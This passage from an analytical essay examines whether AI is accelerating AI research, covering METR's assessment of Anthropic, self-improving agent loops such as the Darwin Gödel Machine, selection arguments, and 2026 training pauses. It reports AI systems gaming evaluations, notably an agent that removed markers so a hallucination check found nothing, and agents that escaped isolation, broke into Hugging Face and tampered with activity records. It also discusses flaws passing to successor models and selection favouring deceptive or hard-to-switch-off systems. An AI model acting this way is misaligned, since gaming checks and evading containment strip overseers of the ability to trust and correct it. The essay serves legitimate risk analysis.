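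The greatest difficulty is that readers cannot check most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public, and METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny says the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Seeing this material might not settle much, because METR says that a lot of it had several plausible interpretations and that even Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to fit it together.

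METR disclosed that one member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticised redactions. The job offer and the risk of losing access are reasons for some caution. If METR had only wanted to please its host, it could have reported a smaller, safer number, although a company about to sell shares might welcome news of rapid progress. I think AI has probably helped speed up Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks, but the public evidence is too limited to distinguish a factor of 1.4 from a factor of 2.

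A doubled pace also does not show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, since the pace may not keep rising. METR compared the past year with an earlier period, which is a good way to detect a change in pace but does not reliably distinguish a single jump from the start of a continuing rise.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by far more than that. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

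Cotra reasons that capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so their growth rates add up. She assumes that compute keeps growing at its old rate, so better algorithms must account for all of the extra progress. If each used to contribute 10 points a year, doubling the total from 20 points to 40 would require 30 from algorithms, three times as much as before. If algorithms had contributed 20 points and compute 10, doubling the total from 30 to 60 would require 50 from algorithms, or 2.5 times as much. She estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

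Next, she assumes that progress in algorithms depends equally on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, so progress is proportional to the square root of each. If compute for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

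The last assumption is that faster progress uses up the easier ideas faster. The remaining ideas then get harder more quickly, but hiring does not speed up, so AI has to help more each month to keep the pace from falling. Cotra therefore raises her estimate of the present uplift to about 10, and says it could plausibly be substantially higher or lower.

She does not spell out the arithmetic behind that last increase, but a simple version shows how much depends on it. Suppose staff and compute for experiments had each been tripling every year, and this was just enough to offset the growing difficulty. If algorithms then improve twice as fast, a year brings two years' worth of extra difficulty, and research effort has to rise 9-fold instead of 3-fold. Compute still triples, so labour has to rise 27-fold. Hiring provides a factor of 3, and AI has to provide the other 9. Over six months, the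 uplift from AI would need to triple. The results for other speeds are as follows:

| Speed of progress in algorithms | Uplift needed at first | Uplift needed after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 4 | 12 |
| 2.5 times as fast | 6 | 32 |
| 3 times as fast | 9 | 81 |

An uplift of 12 is conceivable, but it is hard to believe that AI already makes researchers 81 times as productive. The numbers would be lower if the pace rose gradually, or if staff and hardware had previously been growing more slowly than this. They also fall quickly if METR has overestimated the acceleration. If the overall speed-up were 1.4, and compute and algorithms had contributed equally before, algorithms would have to improve 1.8 times as fast, which would require an initial uplift of only about 3.

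The square root is no more certain. If labour counted for a third of research inputs, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI, the initial uplift would be 8 to 27 instead of 4 to 9. If labour could replace compute more easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 2, it would be about 3 to 6. If the two were strong complements, with an elasticity of 0.5, extra labour could at most double research effort, and no uplift would make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast. So if AI labour did cause most of a doubling, compute for experiments has probably limited progress less than some estimates suggest. METR likewise saw no evidence that experiments, training compute, data or algorithms would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, but it changed its view of these bottlenecks several times during the assessment and is not confident in it.

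Cotra notes that her figure is surprisingly close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. A few months earlier, with the model Mythos 5, they had reported about half that. However, according to Infobae, METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and because faster individuals do not speed up the whole company to the same degree.

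The staff and Cotra may also mean different things by uplift. She means that a researcher gets ten days' worth of everything done in each day, including thinking, reading, writing and talking to colleagues. An engineer who now produces in an hour code that used to take all day might answer "12" while still spending the same time in meetings. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raised this problem about an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Its strict definition of a fourfold gain requires Anthropic to be indifferent between having AI and having staff who could do four hours of any work in one hour without it. According to the post, it was very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that point.

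Cotra also argues that the gains could compound, and that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate put the feedback at 9 per cent a point, below the 15 per cent this requires. They used a fourfold gain in productivity, so a true tenfold gain would change the result considerably. But Cotra derives her tenfold gain from the acceleration, so citing it as independent proof that the loop has become strong enough would be circular. Finding out would require measuring the uplift directly.

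### Who specifies the tasks and who pays for the compute

Dean Ball, who considers the present loop to be weak recursion, raises two objections in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. The first concerns METR's phrase "well-specified tasks". Ball asks who specifies the tasks, and suspects that it is usually human researchers working towards objectives set by managers.

Ball is probably right about how the research works, but METR uses the phrase to describe the tasks in its measure of capability, not the work that AI does inside Anthropic. METR could test a model on the same tasks even if the model ran its own research programme. The interviews are better evidence for Ball's conclusion, because Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly assists them.

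Ball's other objection is about hardware. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but AI agents that write code, design experiments and generate data use inference compute, the hardware that runs finished models. Ball says every leading company has expanded this hardware enormously since METR's baseline period. Seb Krier of Google DeepMind and David Holtz of OpenAI were also sceptical of the results. They said, among other things, that the redactions caused a lack of rigour and that spending on compute seems to be growing even faster than capabilities.

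This objection does not rule out a role for AI in the acceleration, since buying chips to run AI researchers is one way of using AI for research. But it does affect whether the acceleration is self-sustaining. Suppose a company runs ten times as many agents as it did a year ago. If better software let each agent run on a tenth of the computing power, the company could repeat the increase on the same hardware. If it bought ten times as many chips, the next tenfold increase depends on investors and chip factories. METR's public findings do not show how much of the increase came from better software and how much from more chips.

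### Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic" acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, defines when AI has sped up research enough to need special attention. Cotra summarises two conditions from the version that took effect in July 2026. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The second is that the cause is plausibly AI automating research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

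The threshold can therefore be met while people still do much of the work, which is sensible if the danger comes from speed. METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February risk report partly for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. METR also found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a staff survey, and METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing.

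Anthropic's position then shifted over about three months. In its public risk report of August, it said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

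On the same day as its main assessment, METR published a separate review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

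According to thezvi, Anthropic put the acceleration at 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document it published with the model in September. In early November, Anthropic told investors in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the definition. METR's assessment came out a few days later, and Cotra concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

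That conclusion is reasonable but not certain. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 extends well to either side of 2. The policy's baseline is also the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, whereas METR's comparison period may have been unusually slow. If an earlier sustained period was 20 per cent faster than METR's baseline, an acceleration of 1.9 would be less than 1.6 by the policy's standard. However, the policy covers expected as well as observed acceleration, so Anthropic would not have to wait for a year of data.

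A factor of 2 is a convenient round number. The loop does not begin to behave differently there, so a company at 1.9 is in practically the same position as one at 2.1.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded to METR's assessment the day it came out, in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to say by how much. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the acceleration would show other companies how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where the company stands against its policy.

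## Whether a closed loop would be evolution without people

When Samuel Butler traced the descent of machines in 1863, people designed them, built them and decided which designs to keep. In a closed loop, AI systems would do the designing and make most of those decisions. People would naturally call this evolution. Whether it would be evolution by natural selection, and without people, depends on how the loop selects which systems to copy and who supplies the resources it runs on.

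### Variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction

A population evolves by natural selection if its members differ, if later members resemble the ones they came from, and if some kinds leave more successors than others. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, takes these conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin and argues that AI systems are likely to meet them all. (Dan Hendrycks works at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation.)

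A closed loop would probably have variation, since agents would try many designs before settling on one, but it wouldn't have to. If a company's AI plans a single successor, builds it and switches off the old system, there is a line of descent but no population, so there is nothing to select from.

Inheritance is easy to find in a closed loop because, as Hendrycks points out, later systems only need to resemble earlier ones. A model trained from scratch therefore counts as inheriting if it reuses an earlier design, dataset or training environment. The model does not need to copy itself. In most work on evolving neural networks, according to *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, a separate program copies the network and adds mutations by rules that a person wrote. Reproduction is unequal as long as the loop builds on some versions and drops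 others.

These conditions are easy to meet. One of Hendrycks's examples is the web browser, which evolved from Mosaic to Chrome while people designed every version. AI development already meets the conditions while people are involved, so we cannot use them to tell whether people have left the process.

### How much of the change is selection

The Price equation, which Hendrycks uses to show that Darwin's logic is not limited to biology, is more helpful here. It splits the change in the average of some trait into two parts:

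change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w* × Δ*z*)/*w̄*

Here *z* is the trait, such as a test score, *w* is how many successors a system leaves, *w̄* is the average of *w*, and Δ*z* is how far successors differ from their parent. The first term uses covariance, Cov, to measure selection, and it is large if high scorers leave more successors. The second term is an average, E, of the change between parent and successor.

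Suppose one agent scores 40 and leaves one successor, while another scores 60 and leaves three. If the successors are exact copies, selection alone raises the average from 50 to 55. If each parent also repairs some of its faults in its successors, so that each successor scores 10 points more than its parent, the average rises to 65, with 5 points of the gain from selection and 10 from design.

In biology the second part is usually small or harmful, because mutations happen without regard to whether they help. In an AI loop it could be most of the improvement, because an agent can read the record of a failed attempt and work out what to change. An agent can also pass on what it learned in use, whereas a blacksmith's children don't inherit his muscles. If an agent spends six hours discovering that a method fails, it can write this down, and every later agent can start with the note. A loop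 that improves mainly in these ways is closer to engineering than to natural selection, even if no person does the engineering.

The loop also needs a test to decide which systems to keep, and that test could be almost anything. In nature, an animal that leaves more surviving offspring is fitter by definition. A loop could instead keep the systems that are cheapest to run or easiest to switch off, and after enough rounds most of its systems would probably be of that kind.

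### Von Neumann's threshold

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann was puzzled that machines seemed able to make only things simpler than themselves. A machine that stamps out bolts, for example, is much more complicated than a bolt. Living things, however, have descendants as complex as they are, and sometimes more so. He concluded that machines below a critical size produce simpler and simpler descendants, while those above it can make machines more complex than themselves, a process that "if properly arranged, can become explosive". Zhang and colleagues quote this passage in their paper on introspection in language models.

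His solution was a machine that carries a description of itself on a tape. The machine first follows the tape as instructions and builds a second machine. It then copies the tape without interpreting it and gives the copy to the new machine. If the tape weren't used in both ways, the description would have to contain a description of itself, and so on forever. If the tape also describes an extra part, the offspring will have that part and pass it on, so a machine can make something more complex than itself. Von Neumann worked this out before anyone knew the structure of DNA, which cells use in the same two ways.

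In AI development, the training recipe (code, data and settings) could play the role of the tape. Agents that could carry out and improve the whole recipe would be above the threshold in roughly von Neumann's sense. Zhang and colleagues suggest a stricter requirement, that a system be able to recover and modify an adequate description of itself, and they find no evidence that present language models can. That may be necessary for complete self-modification, but a closed loop only has to produce a successor, and engineers already improve training recipes without understanding what each model parameter does.

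The threshold is less useful for predicting what happens next. Von Neumann never defined complexity precisely, so nobody can measure how far a given loop is from the critical size. A machine that made exact copies of itself, without ever improving, would already have passed the threshold. Degeneration has a modern counterpart called model collapse, in which successive models trained on earlier models' output lose variety.

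### Agents that rewrite their own code

Some small loops already run. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built one in which a programming agent edits its own software. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which would change itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible, so the team tested each change instead.

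The process starts with one simple agent, which has a tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. Each of the 80 steps then goes as follows:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring are more likely to become parents, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code.
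3. The program checks that the resulting agent runs and can still edit code. Nearly half failed this check on one benchmark, and the program discarded them.
4. The program tests the survivors on programming tasks and adds them to the archive.

The first agent solved 20 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real faults in Python software, and the best agent solved 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had learned, for example, to edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and to make several attempts and choose the best.

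The team also removed parts of the system to see what they contributed. The Polyglot scores here come from a smaller set of tasks:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20% | 14% |
| No archive, always changes the latest agent | 23% | 14% |
| The first agent writes every change | 39% | 28% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |

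When the first agent wrote every change, the score on SWE-bench still rose by 19 of the 30 points. So only about a third of the gain seems to have depended on the recursive part, in which agents get better at improving agents. The archive of earlier agents mattered more. The line that led to the best agent included two that scored worse than their parents, and a search that kept only the latest version could easily have got stuck at one of them.

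Some of the improvements suited a particular model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks, compared with 19 per cent for the first agent. But the best Polyglot agent, which had evolved with another company's model, raised the same Claude model's score only from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent.

People chose the benchmarks and the rules for picking parents, and the underlying model never changed. When the first agent, kept unchanged, wrote every change, progress tapered off quickly. The full system kept improving for longer, so the gains compounded to some extent. The team leaves open whether a longer run would have kept improving. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

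In another experiment, an agent gamed its evaluation. The model sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result without running anything, and the team wanted the agents to fix this. The agent's code inserted special markers whenever it really used a tool, so a hidden check looked for those markers in the model's own text as a sign that it was imitating tool use. One agent got a perfect score of 2 after only two modifications. It had removed the markers, against instructions, so the check found nothing even though the model still invented results. Selecting parents by score alone would have favored this agent over one that had honestly reduced the problem and scored 1.67.

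### Loops that improve the training of models

The Darwin Gödel Machine never changed the model it ran on, but AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, improved the training of the models it runs on. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a person first supplies instructions, starting code and a program that scores results. Gemini models then propose changes to the code, and the best versions become the starting points for more changes.

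Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system sped up one important calculation in Gemini by 23 per cent, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. The system also found a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which continuously recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources, and simplified a circuit in a forthcoming AI chip. The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) compares scheduling systems and notes that only AlphaEvolve is reported to be used in production.

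These savings are worth a lot of money to Google, but they make for very weak feedback. If a 23 per cent speed-up of one calculation saves 1 per cent of the training time, that calculation took up only about 5 per cent of it, so even doing it instantly would save no more than that. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1 per cent. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing chips. The system had also taken two days to find better rules for managing stored data, a task that had previously taken people months. But the update reports no further cut in Gemini's training time, so there is no sign yet that the first saving led to larger ones.

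In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) at Amazon gave agents a larger part of the process. The agents ran the later training of a 30-billion-parameter Nvidia model for a public competition, and nobody intervened between the set-up and the final entry. In each of four rounds, eight identical agents started from the same human-checked code. One repeated the baseline to measure random variation, and the others tried different changes to the data or training. Another agent then rewrote the next round's search policy, which included a growing list of ideas not to waste money on.

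The agents' competition score rose from 0.80 to 0.82, 0.84, 0.85 and 0.86. The best human entry scored 0.87, and the agents' entry ranked eighth out of about 4,000. The gains shrank from 0.02 to 0.01 a round, perhaps partly because it was hard to score much above 0.87.

In the third round, the agents raised the team's internal test score from 0.84 to 0.93, mostly through better results on one weak type of problem, but the competition score barely moved. The system then changed its policy to look for modifications that might lower the internal score while raising the competition score. In the last round, the internal score fell to 0.89 and the competition score reached its highest value. The loop could detect that the internal test had become misleading only because it had a second test, which people had written and the agents could not change.

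No round started from an earlier winner. Lessons about training carried over between rounds, but the trained model did not become the agent that ran the next round, so better models did not make the loop better at research. The team had first tried specialised agents that built on one another's unfinished work, and found that accidental differences accumulated along with the improvements.

Other systems make more of the improvement process editable. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, selects parents by how well all their descendants perform. Hyperagents can also rewrite the procedure that makes the modifications, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports gains from this approach in several domains. *RSI-Prime* (2026) trains models on the records of agents that trained other models, so that the experience goes into the model itself.

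*FreeEvolve* (2026) comes closest to showing that an AI system can get better at improving AI systems. Its agent runs its own campaign to design better agents and uses the results to learn how to run the next one. Across four environments, it matched or beat systems whose campaigns were designed by people, and it got better with experience. But every agent and judge in the experiment was a Claude model that Anthropic had trained, so the loop was learning to make better use of models whose training was fixed.

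It is harder to tell whether gains compounded in the remaining cases. *EvoTrainer* (2026) changes its own diagnostic tools as it trains a model, and finished 4.39 percentage points above a version engineered by people. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that the Chinese company MiniMax's M2.7 model handles 30 to 50 per cent of the daily work of improving models, while researchers set the goals. M2.7 also ran 100 rounds of changes to an internal programming tool on its own. Compounding would require later rounds to gain more than earlier ones, and we can't tell whether they did from a final margin or a share of the work.

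### Would competition favour AI systems that spread themselves?

In these experiments, people set the criteria for reaching the next round. Hendrycks argues that they may lose this control as companies and armies compete. He reasons that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that it may become a dominant force in AI development because competition weakens the safety measures that would otherwise restrain it. The most influential AI systems would then probably be selfish.

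By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. For example, a company might have two AI assistants, one easy to switch off and the other so involved in payroll and ordering that the business would stop without it. If the company has to cut costs, it will probably drop the first. Nobody designed the second assistant to preserve itself, but it remains, and other companies may copy it. Similarly, Hendrycks expects an agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" to outperform one that never breaks the law, because the first has more options.

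His definition of selfishness is so broad that it weakens the conclusion. He says that an AI system which leaves a person without a job has often behaved selfishly, but by that standard a combine harvester that replaces farm workers is selfish too. The argument is worrying only if competition favours systems that deceive people or resist being switched off, not just systems that many people want to buy.

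The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?*. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry accepts that selection works as well in computers as in living things and tends to produce selfish and aggressive creatures. But developers choose what to copy, so he thinks domestication is a better comparison. He argues in *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs* that even in a highly competitive race, developers can select for helpfulness, just as people bred dogs to be friendly and obedient.

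This is a good reply as long as the breeder can see the trait that matters. Farmers have weeded rice fields by hand for centuries, and because they pulled up the weeds they could recognize, one kind of barnyard grass now has seedlings that look very much like rice. The agent that removed its markers passed inspection in a similar way. Developers who select for helpfulness may get systems that appear helpful whenever somebody is checking.

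Hendrycks's argument is therefore stronger on deception than on a drive to spread. Any imperfect test can favour a system that passes it by deception. Selection favours a drive to spread only if a system's own efforts affect how many copies of it exist. Inside a company, those efforts mostly have no effect, because engineers or their programs make the copies. In a market, they might have an effect if a system can make its users dependent on it. They certainly would if AI systems could copy themselves onto unmonitored computers.

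*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) describes a useful distinction that Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry draw between "breeder" settings, which people control, and open "ecosystem" settings. Rana and Singh want regulators to have measurable thresholds for when a system is evolvable enough to need controls. Much of the disagreement with Boudry is now about timing. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) say Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but thinks they overstate how close it is. They answer that uncertainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective precautions.

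The number of generations also matters. Hendrycks imagines millions of AI generations within a human lifetime, but long training runs would keep the number of new models far lower. An agent's instructions and tools can change much faster, so selection may shape them long before it has much effect on the underlying model.

Closing the loop would not by itself replace selective breeding with natural selection. AI systems could choose their successors using a test that people wrote, and keep only the obedient candidates. If the AI systems could also rewrite the test, people would no longer control the selection, but the new test would not necessarily reward systems for spreading. An AI judge might, for instance, select small systems that finish a task and stop.

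### Design, goals and material supply

A loop can be autonomous in design, in goals or in material supply. It is autonomous in design if AI systems work out what the successor should be and how to make it. It is autonomous in goals if they also decide what counts as better. A company could set an aim once, write a test and never intervene again, and its loop would be closed but still serve a human goal. Material autonomy would mean that AI systems could get chips, electricity, buildings and repairs without human work. The table shows which kinds several common conclusions need:

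| Conclusion | Design | Goals | Material supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research speeds up on existing hardware | In part | No | No |
| AI systems choose the direction of progress | Yes | Yes | No |
| Computing power keeps growing without human labour | Yes | No | Yes |
| Technology evolves with no people at all | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An intelligence explosion through software would only require AI to design its successors without people, and perhaps not entirely without them. The fact that people build the power stations therefore doesn't refute the argument for rapid progress. But even an AI that can design its successor may still need people to keep running.

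Goals are harder to separate from design than the table suggests. A loop can produce results nobody wanted even if people wrote the test, because the systems may learn to satisfy the test without serving its purpose. A-Evolve-Training could correct a misleading internal score only by comparing it with the competition score. A loop that wrote all of its own tests could still find out by experiment whether a model trained faster, but not whether faster training was a worthwhile goal.

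Material supply is furthest from autonomy. Von Neumann left the problem out by imagining a practically unlimited supply of parts floating in a large container, but AI systems need chips from factories that people run, and investors pay for those chips in the hope of a profit. Trammell's figures for electronics also suggest that even the machines that make machines still depend heavily on paid labour.

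This dependence may protect people less than it seems to, because an AI system could buy what it can't make. If it earned money and rented computers through ordinary companies, it could have a fairly secure supply of them while people still did nearly all of the physical work. Natural selection could then begin to favor systems that spread, well before the last row of the table came true. This would require only that a system had enough money or access to have itself copied, and that nobody was deciding which copies to keep.

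## Whether people could still steer or stop the loop

Even a loop that depends on people for its chips and electricity could become hard to control. Chan and colleagues describe three ways an intelligence explosion could make advanced AI more dangerous. Society might have too little time to respond, people might lose the ability to find and fix faults, and whoever was ahead might become too powerful for anyone else to restrain.

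### Threats that arrive before the defences

If AI progress speeds up, the problems it brings, from biological and cyber attacks to job losses, will also come faster. If a law takes two years to draft and pass, and AI improves at ten times the present pace, AI will advance as much in that time as it would in twenty years at the present pace. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

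A faster loop would help defenders too, but perhaps not as much as attackers. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient. If a vaccine needs ten months of research and another ten for production and delivery, making the research ten times as fast cuts the total from 20 months to 11, while a threat that needs only the research arrives ten times sooner. In cyber security, attack and defence are both mostly software and might keep pace, though an organisation can still take weeks to install a fix.

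Ord adds that people learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, its first serious failure may be small enough to study and fix. A loop that makes much larger jumps between models could skip that stage. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of Forethought says that it matters most to go slowly when the most extreme risks emerge.

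### How one flaw could reach every successor

When people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice faults and less practice at recognising them. AI could check the work instead, but Chan and colleagues say that nobody has worked out how to make such checks reliable, and that recent systems have become harder to oversee. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out that faster rounds also leave less time to verify each model before it helps build the next.

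Unlike most software, a model in a closed loop helps build its own replacement, so it can pass on its faults without intending any harm. Suppose training has given a research model a slight tendency to make its results look better than they are. The model writes practice problems for its successor and grades the answers. It tends to accept answers with the same fault, so training strengthens that fault in the successor, which then does the same to the next model. A reviewer from the same family of models may miss the problem because it has the same tendency.

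Whether the flaw survives depends largely on whether any of the checks are independent of the systems that have it. If an independent check has an even chance of catching the flaw in each generation, the flaw has about a 3 per cent chance of getting through five generations. If every check shares the flaw, it may get through all five. The competition score in Amazon's training experiment was an independent check, although an outside test catches only the faults it measures.

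Shorter rounds also give new flaws more opportunities to appear. If each new model has a 1 per cent chance of acquiring a lasting flaw that nobody notices, the chance of getting at least one in a year is about 4 per cent with four models and 21 per cent with 24. (The difference would be smaller if each short round changed less.)

Ord warns that a single unaligned AI, one whose aims differ from those its developers intended, could also corrupt all later ones deliberately. Sarma and colleagues note that AI research agents have an insider's access to a laboratory's code, data and models, so a person who compromised one could subtly influence future systems. Developers could go back to an earlier model, but only if they discovered the flaw and knew roughly when it began.

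Chan and colleagues give an example of AI systems escaping the limits that people set, though not of a system corrupting its successors. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cyber security tests in isolation from one another. Instead they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the company worked out only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. That was a week after the attack ended, which would be a long delay in a fast-moving loop.

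Faster progress would not necessarily end in a loss of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a gap between what AI can do and people's capacity to understand, limit and interrupt it. The gap may widen while safeguards still have enough margin, or it may already be unsafe without widening. There is no agreed measure of either AI's capabilities or people's capacity to control them, so nobody can yet say how much margin is left.

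### When a small lead becomes a large one

Courts, rival companies and foreign governments can restrain a powerful actor only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-act the others. If AI development ran at ten times the present pace, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at today's rate. Instead of a slightly better product, the leading developer might then have a system that its rivals could not defend themselves against.

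Chan and colleagues worry that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that its rivals might threaten or attack it first to prevent this. The danger also exists within countries. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI did more of the state's work, fewer people would be able to refuse.

### How much the replies help

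Chan and colleagues acknowledge that AI could also speed up safety research. Dean Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that every leading company's safety strategy already depends on AI to monitor agents, improve security and study how models work. A company with millions of AI systems doing research could assign many of them to safety, but that would be enough only if people could trust the results. Checking that a model will behave well in untested situations is much harder than timing a training run. A model that had inherited a flaw would also be poorly suited to finding it.

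AI may also become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics or cyber security, long before it becomes superhuman in general. That could give people more time and some early warning, though it is less reassuring if those fields include hacking or AI research.

Another reply is that even a very intelligent system has to wait for experiments, specialised materials and regulators' approval. These delays would slow down many new weapons, but not an attack that needs only computers. They would also slow down defences, as the vaccine example shows. The spread of technology is a better answer to the third risk, because a lead matters less if rivals can soon copy the technology.

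### Was it possible to stop in 2026?

Some people think competition already prevents anyone from choosing to steer or stop the loop. Ellul would probably have agreed, while Winner's idea of drift leaves more room for choice. Several companies held something back in 2026, so the claim can now be checked against real cases.

In August, OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th, according to its post *Path to Astra*. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. A company can evidently stop training when it is worried enough, but two weeks is too short to show whether OpenAI would have kept training paused while a rival overtook it.

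In a broader pause in September, OpenAI suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. One of the incidents behind the decision involved an agent that reached a public chatbot during a training task, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, later said that the pause had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports that they cited it as an example of how hard such decisions are when a company doesn't know whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. A pause is better evidence that people can still choose to stop if it sets the company back, though outsiders have only OpenAI's word that this one did.

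OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported that month. This shows that a company will hold back a product, but not that it will slow the loop, because a model that no customer can buy may still write code and run experiments for its successor.

Anthropic's record is similarly mixed, since it was able to stop the work it considered most dangerous but did not stop development as a whole. In August it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments, the settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. Yet it finished training two more internal models between August and October, according to The Indian Express, and METR found that Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast as before.

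In November Anthropic went further and delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. InfoCom reports that Anthropic said the delay had nothing to do with a safety incident, which makes it a better example of planned restraint than a pause after an accident would be. Still, if a company working at twice its old pace made no progress for six weeks, it would finish in a year what used to take nearly 1.8 years.

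The best evidence on the other side is that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that, under the new policy, the company would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This suggests that a single company may not keep such a promise when it faces competition. It doesn't show that Anthropic cannot stop, since the company paused some of its training six months later.

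Competition also makes a joint pause difficult. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, though agreement might be hard to reach. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of chip maker Nvidia, disagreed. Trump's government has also ruled out mandatory licensing before new models are released, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

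But a government that refuses to slow AI has made a choice. Its refusal is evidence that powerful people want AI to advance quickly, and perhaps that companies will have to restrain themselves without government help, but it doesn't show that nobody could change course.

These episodes show that training can stop, but they do not refute the more modest claim that rivals won't stop for long unless a rule binds all of them. If every leading company paused for a year while able to continue, that would be strong evidence against this claim, but this has not happened.

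### Controls on different parts of the loop

Most of the proposed rules would leave AI research running and change one part of the process:

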